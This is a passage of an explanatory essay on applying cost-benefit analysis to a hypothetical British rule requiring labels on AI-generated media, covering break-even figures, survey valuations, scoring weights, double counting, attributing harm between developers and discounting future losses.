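If a measure costs £200 million and its estimated benefit ranges from £20 million to £1 billion, taking the middle of the range doesn't settle whether the measure is worthwhile, because the middle can be calculated in more than one way. The arithmetic mean is £510 million, which is more than the measure costs. An analyst who is unsure of the order of magnitude might instead use the geometric mean, which is about £141 million and less than the measure costs. To choose between them, the analyst has to judge how likely the high values are, and the range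 doesn't contain that information.

### Asking how large the benefit must be

Officials can use break-even analysis instead of estimating a benefit. They calculate how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost, then ask whether a benefit of that size is believable. For example, in the US Department of Transportation's main estimates for its rule on rear-view cameras, the priced costs exceeded the priced benefits by between $150 million and $355 million. The rule was therefore worthwhile if the unpriced benefits, which included easier parking and sparing parents anguish, were worth at least that much.

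Sunstein suggests ways to keep officials from simply declaring that a rule's benefit is large enough. They may be able to set a lower or upper limit on the benefit, or compare it with something that already has a monetary value, such as a statistical life. If they can do neither, they should state what information is missing and what would have to be true for the benefit to justify the cost. Sunstein accepts that in rare cases none of this will settle the matter and officials will just have to choose.

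### A rule that costs £7 a household

Suppose Britain required AI companies and platforms to label synthetic images, videos and recordings, and that this cost £200 million a year. Assume that British households bear the whole cost and receive all the benefits. With 28 million households, the rule breaks even if the average household gains

£200 million / 28 million = £7.14 a year.

The Korean survey on fact-checking found an average value of 10,652 won a year, about £7.18 at 2020 exchange rates. Across Britain that makes £201 million, so the rule passes by £1 million. The narrow margin is a coincidence, as you can see from the table, where each row changes only one assumption.

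| Change to the calculation | Value per household | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No change | £7.18 | £201 million |
| Lower end of the survey's 95% confidence interval | £6.06 | £170 million |
| Upper end of the interval | £8.30 | £232 million |
| Add 30% for British inflation since 2020 | £9.33 | £261 million |
| Drop half of those who refused to pay, as protesters | £9.30 | £260 million |
| Treat the average as covering only households that would pay | £3.88 | £109 million |
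| Assume people overstated their values threefold | £2.39 | £67 million |
| Assume labels do a quarter as much good as the Korean system | £1.80 | £50 million |

The changes can also be combined. With inflation, threefold exaggeration and a quarter of the effect, the benefit is £22 million. With inflation, the upper end of the interval and half the refusals dropped, it is £391 million. Opponents and supporters of the rule could therefore use the same survey to defend whichever total favours their side.

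None of these rows tests the largest assumption, that British people would value labels on AI fakes as much as Koreans valued warnings about unreliable news in a disaster. The survey suggests that £7 is not an absurd amount for a household to pay for help in judging information, but it can't establish that the rule is worth £200 million.

The £7 is easier to judge when compared with other goods. If people value an hour of free time at £7, the labels would cover their cost by saving each household an hour a year of working out what is real. If Britain values a prevented death at £2 million, a round figure close to the one its transport planners use, preventing 100 deaths a year would also cover the cost. If the labels prevented only 40 deaths, worth £80 million, the remaining £120 million, or £4.29 per household, would have to come from other benefits.

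A government could also pay for a better survey before deciding. Suppose officials think the true benefit is equally likely to be £100 million or £350 million a year. The average is £225 million, so they would adopt the rule and expect to gain £25 million a year after its £200 million cost. If they learned the true figure first, they would adopt the rule only when the benefit was £350 million. They would then gain £150 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of £75 million. Perfect knowledge is worth the difference, £50 million a year. Real surveys are far from perfect, but one that costs £2 million doesn't have to be very accurate to be worth commissioning, unless waiting for the result does a lot of harm.

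### The same rule valued by the risk to free media

The British choice experiment on democracy suggests a much larger benefit if the rule makes government censorship of the media less likely. British adults would each want about £15,400 a year to accept such censorship. Assuming two adults per household, the national total is £862 billion a year, more than a quarter of GDP.

Let C be the yearly cost of the rule, N the number of adults, v the value that each puts on a year of free media, and A the number of years that censorship would last, after discounting later years. The rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of losing free media by

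C / (N × v × A).

A would be 1 if the censorship lasted one year and about 8.6 if it lasted ten, at a discount rate of 3.5%, which the British Treasury has long used. The survey also measured compensation, which is usually about ten times what people would pay, so the table includes a value one-tenth as large. The last column assumes, for illustration, that Britain has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing free media each year.

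| Value per adult per year | Length of censorship | Cut needed in the yearly chance | Share of a 1-in-1,000 risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15,400 | 1 year | 1 in 4,300 | 23% |
| £15,400 | 10 years | 1 in 37,000 | 2.7% |
| £1,540 | 1 year | 1 in 430 | More than the whole risk |
| £1,540 | 10 years | 1 in 3,700 | 27% |

The required cut varies by a factor of nearly 90, enough to affect whether a labelling rule could achieve it. The last column shows each cut as a share of the risk. A labelling rule might conceivably remove 2.7% of the risk, but it is hard to believe that it would remove a quarter, and it can't remove more than 100%. If the yearly risk were 1 in 100, every share would be a tenth as large, and all four rows would be at least possible.

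The calculation also assumes that fakes weaken the press or discredit it with the public, and that a government then finds it easier to censor. Nobody has measured how strong these effects are. The rule could increase the danger if it let officials decide which recordings count as genuine. In the row with the full value and ten years of censorship, if the rule raised the yearly chance of censorship by 1 in 37,000 instead of lowering it, it would do £200 million of expected harm each year in addition to its cost. The large value of free media therefore can't justify the rule by itself.

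### Scores that contain a hidden price

Officials who don't want to put a money value on these harms can try multi-criteria scoring. They score each option on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight that reflects the criterion's importance, and add up the results.

Suppose they compare the £200 million labelling rule with doing nothing, and care only about cost and how long it takes to get a reliable verdict on a suspected fake. They give 100 points for no cost and 0 for £400 million, so the rule gets 50 points for cost. They give 100 points for a one-day wait and 0 for a 15-day wait. If the labels cut the wait from 15 days to eight, the rule also gets 50 points for speed.

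| Weights | Labelling rule | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 60%, speed 40% | 50 | 60 |
| Cost 40%, speed 60% | 50 | 40 |

The weights decide the result, and officials who choose them also put a price on the shorter wait, even if they don't intend to. Each point for cost stands for £4 million. If speed has a weight of 40% and cost has 60%, a point for speed is worth two-thirds as much, or about £2.7 million, and the shorter wait is worth £133 million. If the weights are reversed, the shorter wait is worth £300 million.

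Scoring is still useful when people disagree about what matters, because they can each apply their own weights to the same scores. It can also include criteria, such as fairness, that nobody knows how to measure in a survey. But officials should publish the price that each weight implies. Otherwise, a weight that looks harmless could commit the public to paying £300 million for something it values at much less.

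### Protecting what can't be replaced

When a loss might be irreversible, some economists would set a safe minimum standard. Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the idea for natural resources in 1952, and Richard Bishop developed it for endangered species. Under this standard, society keeps enough of a species or habitat for it to survive unless the cost of doing so is unacceptably high. People whose project threatens a species have to show that saving it would cost too much, and its defenders don't have to prove that it is worth more than the project.

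A minimum standard for public knowledge could be a reporter at every large council's meetings, a secure archive of original recordings, or a broadcaster with enough staff to check what it reports. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, an information collapse is possible. That possibility is a reason to set a minimum, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis handles unknown thresholds badly.

The objection is that almost any loss can be called irreversible, even though a closed newspaper can reopen and public trust has slowly recovered after some scandals. "Unacceptably high" also has to be given a number eventually, so the approach doesn't avoid the question of value. But it does keep protection in place by default when the evidence is insufficient. That default makes most sense for cheap measures that add information, such as an archive, and much less for limits on speech, because a country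 may also find it hard to regain freedom it has given up.

### Counting a benefit twice

Suppose households would pay £7 a year for the labels, partly because the labels would save them an hour of checking. An analyst who adds the value of that hour to the £7 counts the time twice. The same can happen with deaths, if people were thinking of their health when they said what they would pay. It can also happen with newspapers, if the analyst adds subscribers' gains from a trusted paper to the full amount they paid for it.

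It is easy to count a benefit twice when it has an abstract name. OIRA's memo suggests that a return of "freedom of choice" might be a benefit beyond its economic effects. A commentary published by the Yale Journal on Regulation replies that economists already count this freedom. If deregulation lets someone buy more goods or buy them for less, economists measure the gain by what the person would pay and what they save. Similarly, "public trust" may be a separate benefit, or just another name for shorter checks and fewer frauds that the analyst has already priced.

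The values people place on large democratic goods, such as free elections, overlap even more with estimates of economic effects. When British respondents asked for a 72% rise in income to accept the loss of free elections, some may have expected a dictatorship to damage the economy. An analyst who added that sum to the estimated effect of democracy on national income could count the lost income twice. Researchers can reduce the problem by telling respondents to assume that everything else stays the same, though respondents may not believe it.

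Users in the United States get an estimated $183 billion a year in value from AI. This estimate is already lower because of errors that users notice and dislike, so subtracting the cost of those errors would count them twice.

### Dividing the harm between developers

Evaluating a national rule requires only the total harm nationwide. A company's safety team or a court has to know how much of that harm to attribute to one model, and the answer depends on how the figure will be used.

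Suppose someone plans a fake that would do £100,000 of damage, and either of two AI models could make it. If only one company blocks the request, the forger uses the other model and the damage still happens, so each company can truthfully calculate that its safeguard alone would prevent nothing. If both block the request, they prevent the whole £100,000 of damage.

The benefit of blocking the request is zero for a company that acts alone and £100,000 for a regulator that can bind both companies. If a court wants to divide responsibility, it could use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each company adds over every order in which the companies might act. The company that blocks the request second prevents all the damage, and each company is second in half of the possible orders, so each is responsible for £50,000.

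In practice, substitution is usually partial. Suppose forgers use a company's model to make fakes that do £50 million of harm a year, and 80% of them would switch to another model if blocked from this one. A safeguard that blocked them all would prevent £10 million of harm. Counting the full £50 million would exaggerate the benefit fivefold, while assuming that every forger would switch would put the benefit at zero.

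The forger, the platform and the people who share the fake also contribute to the harm. Each may have been necessary for it, so analysts who study them separately could attribute the whole £100,000 to each, for a total of £400,000. Before adding such figures, they should check that the sum doesn't exceed the original loss.

### Losses that arrive late

Cost-benefit analysis gives less weight to future losses than to present ones. A loss of L in t years has a present value of L / (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. American Action Forum gives the rates in the 2003 version of Circular A-4 as 3% and 7%, while the 2023 version had lowered the main rate to 2%. The choice matters most for the slow harms that many people expect from AI:

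| When a loss of £1 billion occurs | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | £820 million | £744 million | £508 million |
| In 30 years | £552 million | £412 million | £131 million |
| In 50 years | £372 million | £228 million | £34 million |

At a discount rate of 7%, a government should spend no more than £34 million now to prevent a £1 billion loss of public knowledge in 50 years. At 2%, the limit rises to about £372 million.

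The value of what is lost may also change over time. If people get richer while reliable information becomes scarcer, they may be willing to pay more for each unit of it. Suppose its value rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 3%. A loss that would cost £1 billion at today's values but happens in 30 years then has a present value of about £746 million, compared with £412 million if the value stayed constant. Environmental economists make the same argument about wild places. But the value could also fall if people get used to doubting everything.

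### Weak numbers and empty boxes

A weak estimate can do harm when officials trust it more than a better-founded written judgement. Frontier Economics mentioned the limitations of its $78 billion estimate for fake news, but the figure is easier to repeat than the caveats. An official who knew only the figure might rank fake news below any problem with a larger total, even though the estimate leaves out most of what people fear about fake news, such as lost trust in elections.

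Leaving a benefit unquantified can mislead just as badly. Frontier Economics warned that readers would be tempted to look only at its quantitative results, in which bans on harmful AI appear mainly as lost sales. A minister who saw only those results would find a cost for every ban and no benefit, and might decide as if the consultants had concluded that the benefit was zero, which they had not.

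Whether a doubtful monetary estimate is worse than none depends on the quality of the non-monetary evidence. If experiments show that labels help people recognise fakes, officials already know something useful about the rule, and a doubtful total based on Korean figures shouldn't outweigh it. If the only other argument is that truth is precious, a rough calculation may first prompt people to ask how much difference the rule would make.

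The break-even figure can go in the empty benefits column of the summary table. For the labelling rule, the table would show a cost of £200 million a year and, under benefits, "worthwhile if the average household gains at least £7.14 a year". Officials could state beside it how many fakes the labels are likely to reach and how many more people recognised fakes in trials. A minister who disagreed would have to explain which of those facts was wrong, or why the help was worth less than £7.14 a year to the average household.
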